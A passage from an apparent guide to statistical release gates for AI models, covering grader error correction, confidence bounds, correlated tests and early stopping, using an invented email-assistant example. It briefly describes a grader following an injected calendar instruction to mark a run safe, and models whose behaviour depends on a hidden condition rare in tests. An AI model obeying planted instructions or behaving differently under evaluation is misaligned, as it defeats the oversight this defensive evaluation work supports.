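Instead of correcting the result, a team can adjust the limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the allowed failure rate into the rate that the grader would report at that limit:

adjusted limit = false-flag rate + (sensitivity − false-flag rate) × allowed rate

The false-flag rate is 1 − specificity. For an allowed rate of 1%, the adjusted limit is 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.01 = 1.89%. The limit is then lowered to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the grader, so that an unacceptable candidate has only about a 5% chance of passing.

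With the 300 human labels above, the email assistant's limit falls to about 0.7%. Even a perfect assistant would almost certainly fail, because false flags alone come to 1%. With 2,000 labelled acceptable answers, the limit is about 1.5%, and a perfect assistant would pass. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations become less precise when failures are rare.

For rare failures, it may be better to have people grade a random sample than to use their labels to validate an AI grader. At a 1% failure rate, labelling 300 random runs would give a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if the same number of labels were used for validation. When Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of chatbots, human labelling also gave the less variable estimate each time. On an easier benchmark, an AI grader did better.

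The AI grader is much more useful if people read everything it flags, as Google DeepMind's staff did for Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the example, reviewers would read 189 flagged runs and confirm 90 failures. Dividing 90 by the grader's sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimated 100 failures, or 1%, with a margin of about 0.2 percentage points. This takes 289 human labels, including the 100 known failures used to measure sensitivity.

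The weak point is then the sensitivity figure. If the real failures include a kind that was missing from the known ones, and the grader catches only 60% overall, then 90 confirmed failures imply 150 in total, or 1.5%. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs is a weak check, because if 10 of the 9,811 are missed failures, a sample of 200 would include at least one only about 18% of the time. It makes more sense to measure sensitivity on as many different kinds of known failure as possible.

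In *prediction-powered inference*, people label a random sample of the runs, and the team subtracts the grader's average error on that sample from its overall result. The team doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity. If the grader flags 2.0% of the sample and people find failures in 1.2%, the grader is 0.8 percentage points too high, and the observed 1.89% becomes 1.09%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this estimate varies less than the one from Rogan and Gladen's formula. But Lee and colleagues showed that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if failures are more or less common among the labelled answers than in the test. Rogan and Gladen's formula therefore suits a labelled set with many known failures added, as long as the grader's error rates are the same on that set as in the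 test.

Those error rates can differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the AI grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. The email team should therefore label fresh answers from each candidate.

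A correction formula can't recover the true defect rate when the grader flags nothing, because it turns an observed rate of zero into a corrected rate of zero or less. Zhang and colleagues studied an automatic gate on their company's ordering agent. It passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which people confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of conversations, the AI grader wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation, but its rubric had no category for these, and it scored 113 of them under "brand voice". Those scores had no effect on the gate, because the company had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

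### Scoring severity separately

A single harm score can hide how often failures happen and how bad they are. Suppose one assistant leaks a password (severity 10) in 1 run out of 100, and another reveals a meeting time (severity 1) in 10 runs out of 100. Both have an average score of 0.1, but most users would much prefer the second. The team should record whether each run failed and, separately, how severe the failure was, so that it can set a stricter limit for severe failures.

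*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a scoring system that Scale AI uses for cybersecurity. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers and other clients, so it has a commercial interest in demand for it. Its graders give each conversation two scores. They score the user's request before reading the answer, because a request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous and less so when it is harmless. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target.

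The two scores set the severity, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). A working scanner is rated medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. Graders ignore cover stories such as "I am a penetration tester". They also score the conversation as a whole, since three harmless-looking answers may add up to a working tool. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Scale words requests on the same topic in four ways to check that a model becomes more cautious only as the risk rises.

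In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI grader counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for a model with downloadable weights. All the closed models from leading developers stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

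False flags could hardly explain the difference between 44% and 1%, but they matter a lot for the lowest scores. One percent of 1,849 prompts is about 18 answers, and a grader with a specificity of 0.99 would wrongly flag about that many from a model that never failed. The percentages count violations of every severity, so a client deciding on a release would also need the number of critical findings. Each prompt was a single message, so the results do not cover tasks that attackers split across several messages.

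Rubrics also differ in what they treat as harm. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-point scale and counted answers at level 3 (partial compliance) or above as harmful. They judged whether the model was willing to help, so malicious code could count even if it would not run. The same code would probably score lower under Scale's rubric, because the user would still have to make it work. Scoring willingness suits a test of trained refusals, while Scale's approach comes closer to measuring the real danger.

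### When the grader changes or shares the candidate's weaknesses

Developers often replace an AI grader when a newer model comes out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three such upgrades on the same stored research proposals. One new grader was more lenient than the one it replaced. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different, specific explanation for each. On code reviews, its scores still separated good work from bad. Results may differ again for safety answers, so teams have to test a new grader on their own material.

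Zhang and Yang recommend running about 200 gradings on a fixed set of examples before switching to a new grader. If all the scores have shifted but their order is the same, the team can recalibrate. If the order has changed, the team has to regrade the old answers with the new grader. If the scores no longer separate good answers from bad, the team should not use the new grader. A change to the grader's instructions calls for the same check. One change studied in *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same model and only told it to score more strictly.

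New kinds of cases can make a grader less accurate even if the grader itself hasn't changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement with people "judge drift". If the email assistant starts joining video calls, the team will need human labels for those runs before it can trust the grader on them.

The grader may also share the candidate's blind spots, especially if both come from the same model family. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* notes that AI graders can favour longer answers and answers from their own family, and proposes a statistical model that estimates these preferences together with the main result. A more direct danger for the email assistant is that the grader reads the same calendar invitation, including the attacker's instruction, and may follow it. An attacker could also add a line telling any reviewer to mark the run as safe. A grader from another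 family may not follow instructions that the candidate follows, but the program that checks the outbox never interprets the attacker's text, so if it finds a leak, the team should fail the run even if the AI grader passes it.

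## The statistical test behind a single release gate

The email assistant's original gate blocked any candidate that forwarded private mail in more than 2 of 400 mailboxes, or 0.5%. Although this threshold is half the 1% allowed failure rate that the team later derived from its threat model, a candidate that leaks in just over 1% of cases would still pass about 24% of the time, because a sample of 400 often contains fewer failures than average. To fix the gate, the team has to decide how often it can accept passing such a candidate and then calculate how many cases it needs to test. The figures for the assistant are again invented, and the calculations assume a grader that makes no errors.

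### What the data must overturn

A gate can mistakenly pass a candidate that does not meet the requirement (*false clearance*) or block one that does (*false rejection*). A statistical test keeps a default assumption unless the data overturn it, and the choice of default determines which mistake's rate the team controls.

Suppose the team assumes the assistant is acceptable and blocks it only if the number of failures would be less than 5% likely at a true failure rate of 1%. The table shows what happens to a bad candidate that leaks 5% of the time.

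| Test cases | Failures needed to block | Chance that the bad candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 91% |
| 50 | 3 | 54% |
| 500 | 10 | less than 0.1% |

Under this rule, a team that wants to release has a reason to test as little as possible. It is safer to assume that the candidate fails the requirement until the data show otherwise, so that a shortage of data counts against the release. Fifty cases are then never enough to clear a candidate, because a candidate with a 1% failure rate would pass all fifty about 61% of the time.

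Pesticide regulators have faced the same choice. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) describes how field studies traditionally tested for a significant harmful effect and often treated failure to find one as evidence of safety, even though a small study can easily miss a real effect. The European Union's revised 2023 honeybee guidance moves to tests in which the study has to show that any effect is smaller than a set limit.

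### The exact bound

After the test, the team has a number of cases, n, and a number of failures, k. It needs to know how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. The *one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound*, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934, is the rate u at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

sum over i = 0 to k of C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The candidate passes if u is at most the allowed failure rate. For 2 failures in 400 cases, u is about 1.6%, so the original gate could not show that the assistant meets a 1% limit.

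With no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. Setting u to the allowed rate p gives the number of clean cases that the team needs:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Dividing 3 by the allowed rate gives a good approximation. The team needs 473 cases if it wants to tolerate one failure and 628 if it wants to tolerate two.

The 95% confidence level and the 1% limit are separate choices. *CORE-RL* (2026) explains that the confidence level deals with the uncertainty of a finite sample, while the limit is the amount of risk the developer will accept. A team worried about a more serious leak could require 99% confidence in the same 1% limit, which takes 459 clean cases. A 95% confidence level means only that a candidate above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. Neither the confidence level nor the limit is the probability that a released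 candidate is good.

The bound also helps readers interpret reports of zero failures. In an experiment in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation system raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. With a finer division into 54 units, and still no false alarms, the limit was 5.4%. Readers can't calculate this limit from "0%" alone. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers and found that they used different units. One result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and another counted whole tasks that each allowed 30 attempts. Without the number of cases and the rounding rule, readers can't tell whether "0%" means no failures.

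### Giving good candidates a fair chance

A gate that allows no failures needs the fewest cases, but it blocks many good candidates. A test's *power* is the chance that a candidate with a given acceptable failure rate will pass. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives an exact method for calculating it, in which the team finds the largest number of failures the gate allows, then computes the binomial probability of that many or fewer at the candidate's true rate.

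| Cases | Failures allowed | Passes at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.2% | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% | 5% |

All three gates are equally likely to reject a candidate at the limit. But an assistant that leaks only once in 500 attacks would fail the smallest test almost half the time, and its developers might spend weeks looking for a fault that isn't there. More than doubling the number of cases cuts the chance of failing to 13%.

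The test can still block acceptable candidates whose failure rates are close to the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the allowed one. For the email assistant that would be 0.5%, and even the largest test in the table would block it 61% of the time. To pass it about 82% of the time, the team would need roughly 1,940 cases, with up to 12 failures allowed. It may take less work to improve the assistant until its failure rate is well below the limit. The team should make this calculation before testing. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) also shows that each additional gate is another chance to reject a good candidate.

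### When 628 cases count as 254

These calculations treat every case as an independent random draw from the inputs that the threat model describes, but test suites are rarely built that way. The calendar suite has 628 cases from 40 templates, but 12 of those templates are harmless look-alikes, which cannot reveal a leak. Suppose the team replaces those 12 with attack templates, giving 628 attack cases from 40 templates, and the people repairing the assistant have seen none of them.

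Cases from one template tend to share a result, and the *intra-cluster correlation* measures how strongly. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. The *design effect* is the factor by which the correlation shrinks the useful sample:

design effect = 1 + (cases per template − 1) × correlation

With 15.7 cases per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 14.7 × 0.1 = 2.47. The 628 cases therefore count as about 254 independent ones (628 ÷ 2.47), which is fewer than the 299 needed. Even a run with no failures would give an upper limit of about 1.2%, so the gate would block the candidate.

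Adding more versions of the same templates helps less and less. At this correlation, 40 templates can never count as more than 400 independent cases (40 ÷ 0.1), however many versions the team writes. If the team used 204 templates with four cases each, the design effect would fall to 1.3, and the 816 cases would count as about 628 independent ones. Writing 164 new templates is much more work than translating the existing 40, but the translations add little information.

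The team also has to estimate the correlation. It can't learn much from a candidate that hardly ever fails, so it may have to use results from earlier, weaker versions. The adjustment is approximate, especially when failures are rare. Exact bounds require independent cases. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), which uses the same bound in medicine, states its guarantee for one decision per patient and warns that it does not automatically cover several decisions about the same patient.

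In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI developers to borrow standard methods from other experimental sciences. A *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in a result. On MGSM, which contains the same maths questions in many languages, Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large, a design effect of about 3.5. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent finding that typical evaluation software still reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

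### More runs or more cases

Running every case several times creates the same kind of dependence. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, answering each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and answering four times reduces it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against making a model's answers less random just to get a steadier score, since the team would then be testing a model that behaves differently from the one it plans to release.

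Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the team wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

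For the email assistant, the team needs the generalized figure, because attackers won't limit themselves to the team's templates. In OpenAI's dots test, the agents resisted all 16,600 attacks, in 100 runs with 166 attack emails each. If the runs used the same 166 emails, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 0.018% for repeated delivery of those emails. For new emails of the same kind, the limit could be as high as 1.8%, a hundred times higher, if each email either always works or never does.

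Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and fitted *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method usually gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks on which a group of models scored about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others, so adding questions would help. On logic questions, more of the variation came from different answers to the same question, so running each question more times would help.

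### Comparing a candidate with the previous model

For qualities with no agreed limit, such as how well the assistant handles ordinary requests, the team can test whether the candidate is worse than the released version. The team should run both on the same cases and compare the results case by case.

Suppose the old version handles 900 of 1,000 requests correctly and the candidate handles 880 of the same requests correctly. The candidate fails on 50 requests that the old version got right, and succeeds on 30 that the old version got wrong. The other 920 results are the same for both versions and give no evidence about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 80 changed results would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and 50 or more losses would occur only about 2% of the time. This calculation is the exact one-sided form of *McNemar's test* (1947). An analysis that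 ignored the fact that both versions handled the same requests would give a probability of about 8%, and the team might dismiss the drop as noise.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether ways of running models more efficiently make them worse. In one experiment, they ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with part of its calculations at lower precision. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points on 20,282 questions, but the drop was statistically significant (p = 0.025). A rule that ignores drops below 2 points would have missed it.

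They also found that between 1.3% and 2.8% of a smaller model's scores changed when they reran it or moved it to different hardware, because small rounding differences can alter an answer. Changed results are therefore evidence of damage only if losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. Questions whose results never change can be left out to save time. In ten reruns of a model on a 12,032-question benchmark, 5,604 questions always gave the same result, and removing them kept most of the changes the test needs.

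The test assumes by default that nothing got worse, so the gate blocks a release only when there is strong evidence of harm. The test detects drops well in a large evaluation, but in a small one a team might miss a real drop because it had too little data. A very large evaluation can flag a loss too small for any user to notice.

In a *non-inferiority test*, the team instead assumes that the candidate is worse than the old version by at least some margin, and passes it only if the data rule that out. For success rates, *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) requires the lower confidence bound on the difference, candidate minus old version, to be greater than the negative of the margin.

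In the example, the candidate is 2 points worse, and the 95% lower bound is about −3.5 points. The candidate fails with a 3-point margin and passes with a 4-point one, even though the team can be fairly sure that it is slightly worse. If the team had tested only 50 requests, with two losses and two gains, the measured difference would be zero, but the lower bound would be about −6.6 points and the candidate would fail with either margin.

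The team has to set the margin before seeing the data because the margin can decide the result. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. A smaller margin requires more requests. With a 3-point margin, the team needs about 550 requests for an 80% chance of passing if the two versions are equally good and 8% of results change between them.

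*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a study of compressed coding models, shows how close such decisions can be. It used a 3-point margin, or about 16 of its 542 tasks. After correction for testing several model sizes, compression passed easily at one size, but at two others the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Related cases need an adjustment here too, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a non-inferiority test for them. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns that resampling whole groups of cases, a common remedy, is unreliable when there are only a few groups. The leak test still needs its own fixed limit, because a candidate can match a predecessor that was never good enough.

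### One failure in a million

A 1% limit is practical to test because failures at that rate soon show up. For an allowed rate of one in a million, the zero-failure formula gives 2,995,731 cases. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, puts the cost of one agent run at between one cent and one dollar, so the test would cost roughly $30,000 to $3 million. A single failure would block the release, and the team would have to repair the candidate and start again. The cases would also have to be independent, so the team couldn't make them from a few hundred templates.

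Even a limit of one failure in a million requests would be too loose for some harms. A service that handles a billion requests a day would produce about a thousand failures daily. For a catastrophe such as help with a working biological weapon, a developer might want fewer than one such failure over the product's lifetime, and no practical number of test runs could show that.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this as a theorem. For any maximum number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a result of zero harms can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. If the grader also counts borderline answers as harm, the measured rate rises and may become high enough to test. For the email assistant, the team would also record attempted leaks that a filter stopped, because these are more common than completed leaks. It would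 still need evidence about how often the filter fails.

Splitting the problem into layers can help. Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would together fail once in a million if their failures were unrelated, and about 900 test cases with no failures could support the three separate rates. But the same unusual attack may get past all three, so the team would do better to test each safeguard on attacks that have already got past the earlier ones. That would measure how often each safeguard fails when the earlier ones have failed, without assuming that the failures are unrelated. Finding enough such attacks becomes harder with each layer.

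A release test can also mislead when its cases differ from real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests but common in use. If the condition occurs in one test case in 1,000, a team that runs 299 cases has about a 74% chance of missing it entirely. The model can then pass even if it always fails when the condition is present. The paper concludes that developers need other safeguards against such models, for example monitoring after release or studying the model's internal workings.

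A release gate based on counting failures is therefore not enough on its own for a decision about catastrophic risk. The developer needs evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that its safeguards would hold against people trying to defeat them. Failure counts can still provide some of that evidence, such as how often a filter misses a known kind of attack.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

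Some methods get more information from each test input than a single pass or fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five openly available models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the questions produced a harmful one. After 10,000 tries, 74% had produced at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so testing one answer per question would have missed this difference between the models.

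To avoid so many runs, the researchers used *importance sampling*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. For example, a harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the altered version counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. The average of these weights across all samples estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside tester may not. Innocently rewording a question could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

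Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, went further and predicted how bad the worst inputs would be in a much larger set than they had tested. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each test input's probability, p, of producing the bad behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that exceed it.
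4. Extend the line to rarer inputs.

Suppose that, among the email assistant's attacks, the worst 1 in 100 has a leak probability p of at least 0.1%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. The value of −ln p then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of one-third. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast leak probability is then about 4.6% for the worst 1 in 10,000 attacks and about 13% for the worst 1 in 100,000. The team would expect some attacks in a large release to leak much more often than any in its test, where no attack had leaked more than about once in a hundred tries.

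When Jones and colleagues used 900 inputs to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests of worst-case inputs, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

The forecast assumes that the scores stay close to a straight line well beyond the tested range, and that the test inputs include the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures in use. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test inputs and the inputs in use came from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) showed that the forecast can be too low when the assumptions fail. They used real user messages marked as toxic to forecast how likely a model was to start its answer with an offensive word.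 The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, and by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error.

They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. The training may eventually make such forecasts more dependable, but the experiments used artificial settings, a password game and a simple grid world. For now, a high forecast is a good reason to hold a release back. A low forecast is weak evidence for going ahead, because a kind of attack missing from the test does not affect the line.

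### Looking at the results early

Large tests take time and money, so teams want to stop as soon as the answer seems clear, but stopping early can weaken a gate that uses the exact bound. Suppose a team passes the candidate if it has no failures in 299 cases. Otherwise the team continues to 473 cases and allows one failure, and then to 628 and allows two. Each check alone has a 5% risk of clearing a candidate whose true failure rate is 1%, but the whole procedure has a risk of about 9.3% because the candidate gets three chances to pass. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that with unlimited checks of an ordinary p-value, the test will eventually reject even a true default assumption.

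It is always safe to stop testing early to *block* a release. If the plan allows two failures in 628 cases, a third failure means the release fails the test, whatever the results of the remaining cases.

To pass a candidate early, the team needs a sequential test, a method that dates back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. *AgentAssay* adapts Wald's version to regression tests of agents. More recent versions use an *e-process*, which works like a bet against the default assumption, in this case that the assistant's leak rate is 1% or more. The team starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the rate is 0.2%. Each clean case multiplies the money by 0.998 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.008, and each leak multiplies it by 0.002 ÷ 0.01, or 0.2. If the default assumption is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore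 check after every case and pass the candidate once the total reaches 20 dollars, with a false-clearance risk of at most 5%.

This freedom means that the best candidates need a longer run. Without any leaks, the assistant passes after 373 cases, compared with 299 in the fixed test. With one leak it needs 574, and with two it needs 775. However, an unlucky early leak no longer ends the test, and the team can keep adding cases without having planned the total in advance. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same stopping rule and selects the most informative cases to grade, to try to reduce the number needed.

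Other stopping rules are designed to produce a precise score. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the uncertainty about a score is small enough. In nine trial settings, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs with little change in the scores. However, those settings allowed a margin of about 2.5 points either way, which is far too coarse for a 1% limit. Users can set a smaller margin, but that takes more runs. The tool's stopping rule is more conservative when the estimated rate falls below 1%, but the lowest score in the trials was about 5%, so the reported savings do not apply to rare failures. The tool is better suited to tests that only track a quality than to the assistant's leak gate.

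Zhou and colleagues extend the betting approach to testers who, like red teamers, choose each new case in light of earlier results. They test two opposing claims. One is that the system performs at or above the limit on every sizeable group of inputs, and the other is that the tester's strategy will eventually find a group on which it doesn't. Rejecting the first claim shows that the system has a weakness, and this sometimes took as few as 20 observations. Rejecting the second shows only that the system withstood this particular tester. This supports a general claim of robustness only if the tester's strategy would eventually find a weakness if one exists. A team can prove that for some automated search methods, but hardly for a person following hunches.

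## Many gates at once, and the same gate used many times

The email assistant has to pass other gates besides the leak gate. The team may also limit how often the assistant deletes mail without being asked or refuses a harmless request. When a candidate fails, the team repairs it and tests again, so the same gate may run ten times before a release. Adding gates for other requirements does not raise the 5% risk of false clearance calculated for a single gate, but repeated attempts at the same gate do.

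### Requirements that must all be met

Suppose the assistant has ten requirements, each with its own gate that passes an unacceptable candidate at most 5% of the time, and a candidate must pass all ten gates. (These numbers are also invented.) A candidate that leaks too much mail has at most a 5% chance of release, however well it does on the other nine gates, because it must still pass the leak gate. The team therefore doesn't have to make each gate stricter just because there are many.

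Requiring a candidate to pass many gates makes it more likely that a good one will be rejected. A gate with 628 cases and two allowed failures passes a candidate with a true failure rate of 0.2% about 87% of the time. If ten such gates gave independent results, a candidate that good on every requirement would pass them all only about 25% of the time (0.87¹⁰). Using 1,182 cases per gate, almost twice as many, and allowing six failures keeps the risk of false clearance at 5% and raises the good candidate's chance of passing all ten to about 90%.

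Counting passes makes sense only when several imperfect tests measure the same requirement. Releasing any candidate that passes nine gates out of ten would cost less, but the team could then release an assistant that did well on nine unrelated tests even if it leaks mail. Pollanen warns against using a pass count to waive mandatory requirements, which belong in separate checks that a candidate must pass in full.

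It isn't always obvious whether tests should be pooled or gated separately. The invoice tests and the calendar tests both measure leaks, but attackers can switch formats, so each format needs its own gate, just as it needs its own allowed failure rate. Pooling would better suit twelve rough benchmarks of how well the assistant follows long instructions.

### Several imperfect tests of one requirement

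To work out how many tests in a pool a candidate should have to pass, Pollanen treats each candidate as either acceptable or unacceptable and gives every test two error rates. The *miss rate* is the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes the test, and the *false-alarm rate* is the chance that an acceptable one fails it. In the main example, the miss rate is 30%, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and there are 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one. The goal is for a candidate that clears the gate to have a 99% chance of being acceptable.

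If the tests err independently and a candidate must pass all of them, eight tests are enough. An unacceptable candidate passes all eight with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.0066%, so on average 0.066 of the 1,000 get through. An acceptable one passes with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so about 6.6 of the 10 get through. Acceptable candidates then make up 99% of those cleared. With seven tests, they would make up only 97%.

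Real tests often share blind spots. Pollanen represents this with a *one-factor model*, in which each candidate gets a score on each test:

score = √ρ × shared factor + √(1 − ρ) × chance effect on this test

The shared factor and the chance effect are both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The candidate passes a test if its score exceeds a threshold, which Pollanen sets so that each test keeps the stated error rates. For an unacceptable candidate, the shared factor represents how hard its flaw is for the whole suite to detect. The correlation ρ is 0 if the tests err independently, and as it approaches 1, extra tests add almost nothing.

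The table gives the number of tests needed for 99% reliability when a candidate must pass every one.

| Correlation between tests (ρ) | Tests needed | Acceptable candidates that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

An unacceptable candidate that has passed several correlated tests probably has a well-hidden flaw, so it is likely to pass the next test too. Each added test therefore catches a smaller share of the remaining bad candidates, while still rejecting some good ones by mistake. Pollanen proves that, in this model, a team can reach any reliability short of 100% by adding tests and requiring candidates to pass them all, but that the share of good candidates kept then falls towards zero.

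A better rule is to choose the most lenient gate that meets the target, because raising the required number of passes can only reject more good candidates. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes gives 99% reliability and keeps nearly every good candidate, whereas requiring 8 out of 8 rejects a third of them. As the correlation grows, the gate has to be stricter. At a correlation of 0.1, a candidate needs 19 passes out of 20, and 74% of the good ones get through. At 0.3, even requiring 20 out of 20 falls short of the target. A suite of 80 tests can reach it, but only by requiring all 80 passes, which rejects 72% of the good candidates.

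### Choosing among 500 checkpoints

In Pollanen's worked case, a training run has produced 500 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. About 2% are acceptable, so 10 are good and 490 are bad. The team has 12 benchmarks with the same error rates as before, and it assumes a correlation of 0.2 without having measured it. The table shows what happens if that assumption is right and if the true correlation is 0.4.

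| Passes required, of 12 | True correlation | Good checkpoints kept | Chance that a cleared checkpoint is good | Bad checkpoints cleared, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.2 | 86% | 79% | 2.3 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 62% | 94% | 0.4 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 86% | 40% | 12.8 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 69% | 62% | 4.3 |

No gate reaches 99% reliability with these 12 benchmarks, even if the team is right about the correlation. The team can add benchmarks or openly accept a lower standard, but it shouldn't treat passing every benchmark as proof that it met the target. A wrong guess about the correlation does more damage than relaxing the gate by one test. If the true correlation is 0.4, the strictest gate clears about ten times as many bad checkpoints as the team expected, and the number of benchmarks needed for 99% reliability rises from 22 to 216.

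A team can also get a guarantee without the one-factor model by running its gate on candidates already known to be good or bad and calculating exact bounds on both error rates. To choose among 20 possible gates when there are 100 bad candidates for every good one, the team needs about 221,000 known bad candidates if the gate passes at least 30% of the good ones, and about 682,000 if it passes only 9.7%. Both figures assume that no bad candidate passes. Each candidate is a whole model, not a test case, and checkpoints from one training run may be too similar to count separately. If good and bad candidates were equally common, the same formula would require about 2,200 bad ones, still far more than most developers could collect.

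Pollanen calculated all of these results from a model, not from measurements of real release processes. Pollanen assumes that every test has the same error rates and that a single shared factor explains the correlation between tests. Teams can't estimate that correlation from a public leaderboard, where scores on different benchmarks rise together partly because some models are better. They would have to measure it separately among good models and among bad ones.

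The number of tests needed also depends on the pool of candidates. A team with one carefully repaired candidate may think it as likely to be good as bad, and would then need four independent tests rather than eight to reach 99% reliability. The exact numbers are therefore a poor guide for any particular product, but the email assistant's team can still learn from them that a new test built from the same templates, or scored by the same AI grader, may add much less protection than they expect.

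### Trying again after a failure

Suppose the assistant's leak rate is just above the limit, so that it has a 5% chance of passing the gate. If the team tests it on ten independent sets of cases, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The team may make a small change before each attempt and believe that the last change fixed the problem, even if none of the changes had any effect.

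Reusing the same cases makes this worse, because the repairs may fit only those cases (*overfitting*). The chance of passing can then approach 100% even if the assistant is barely safer.

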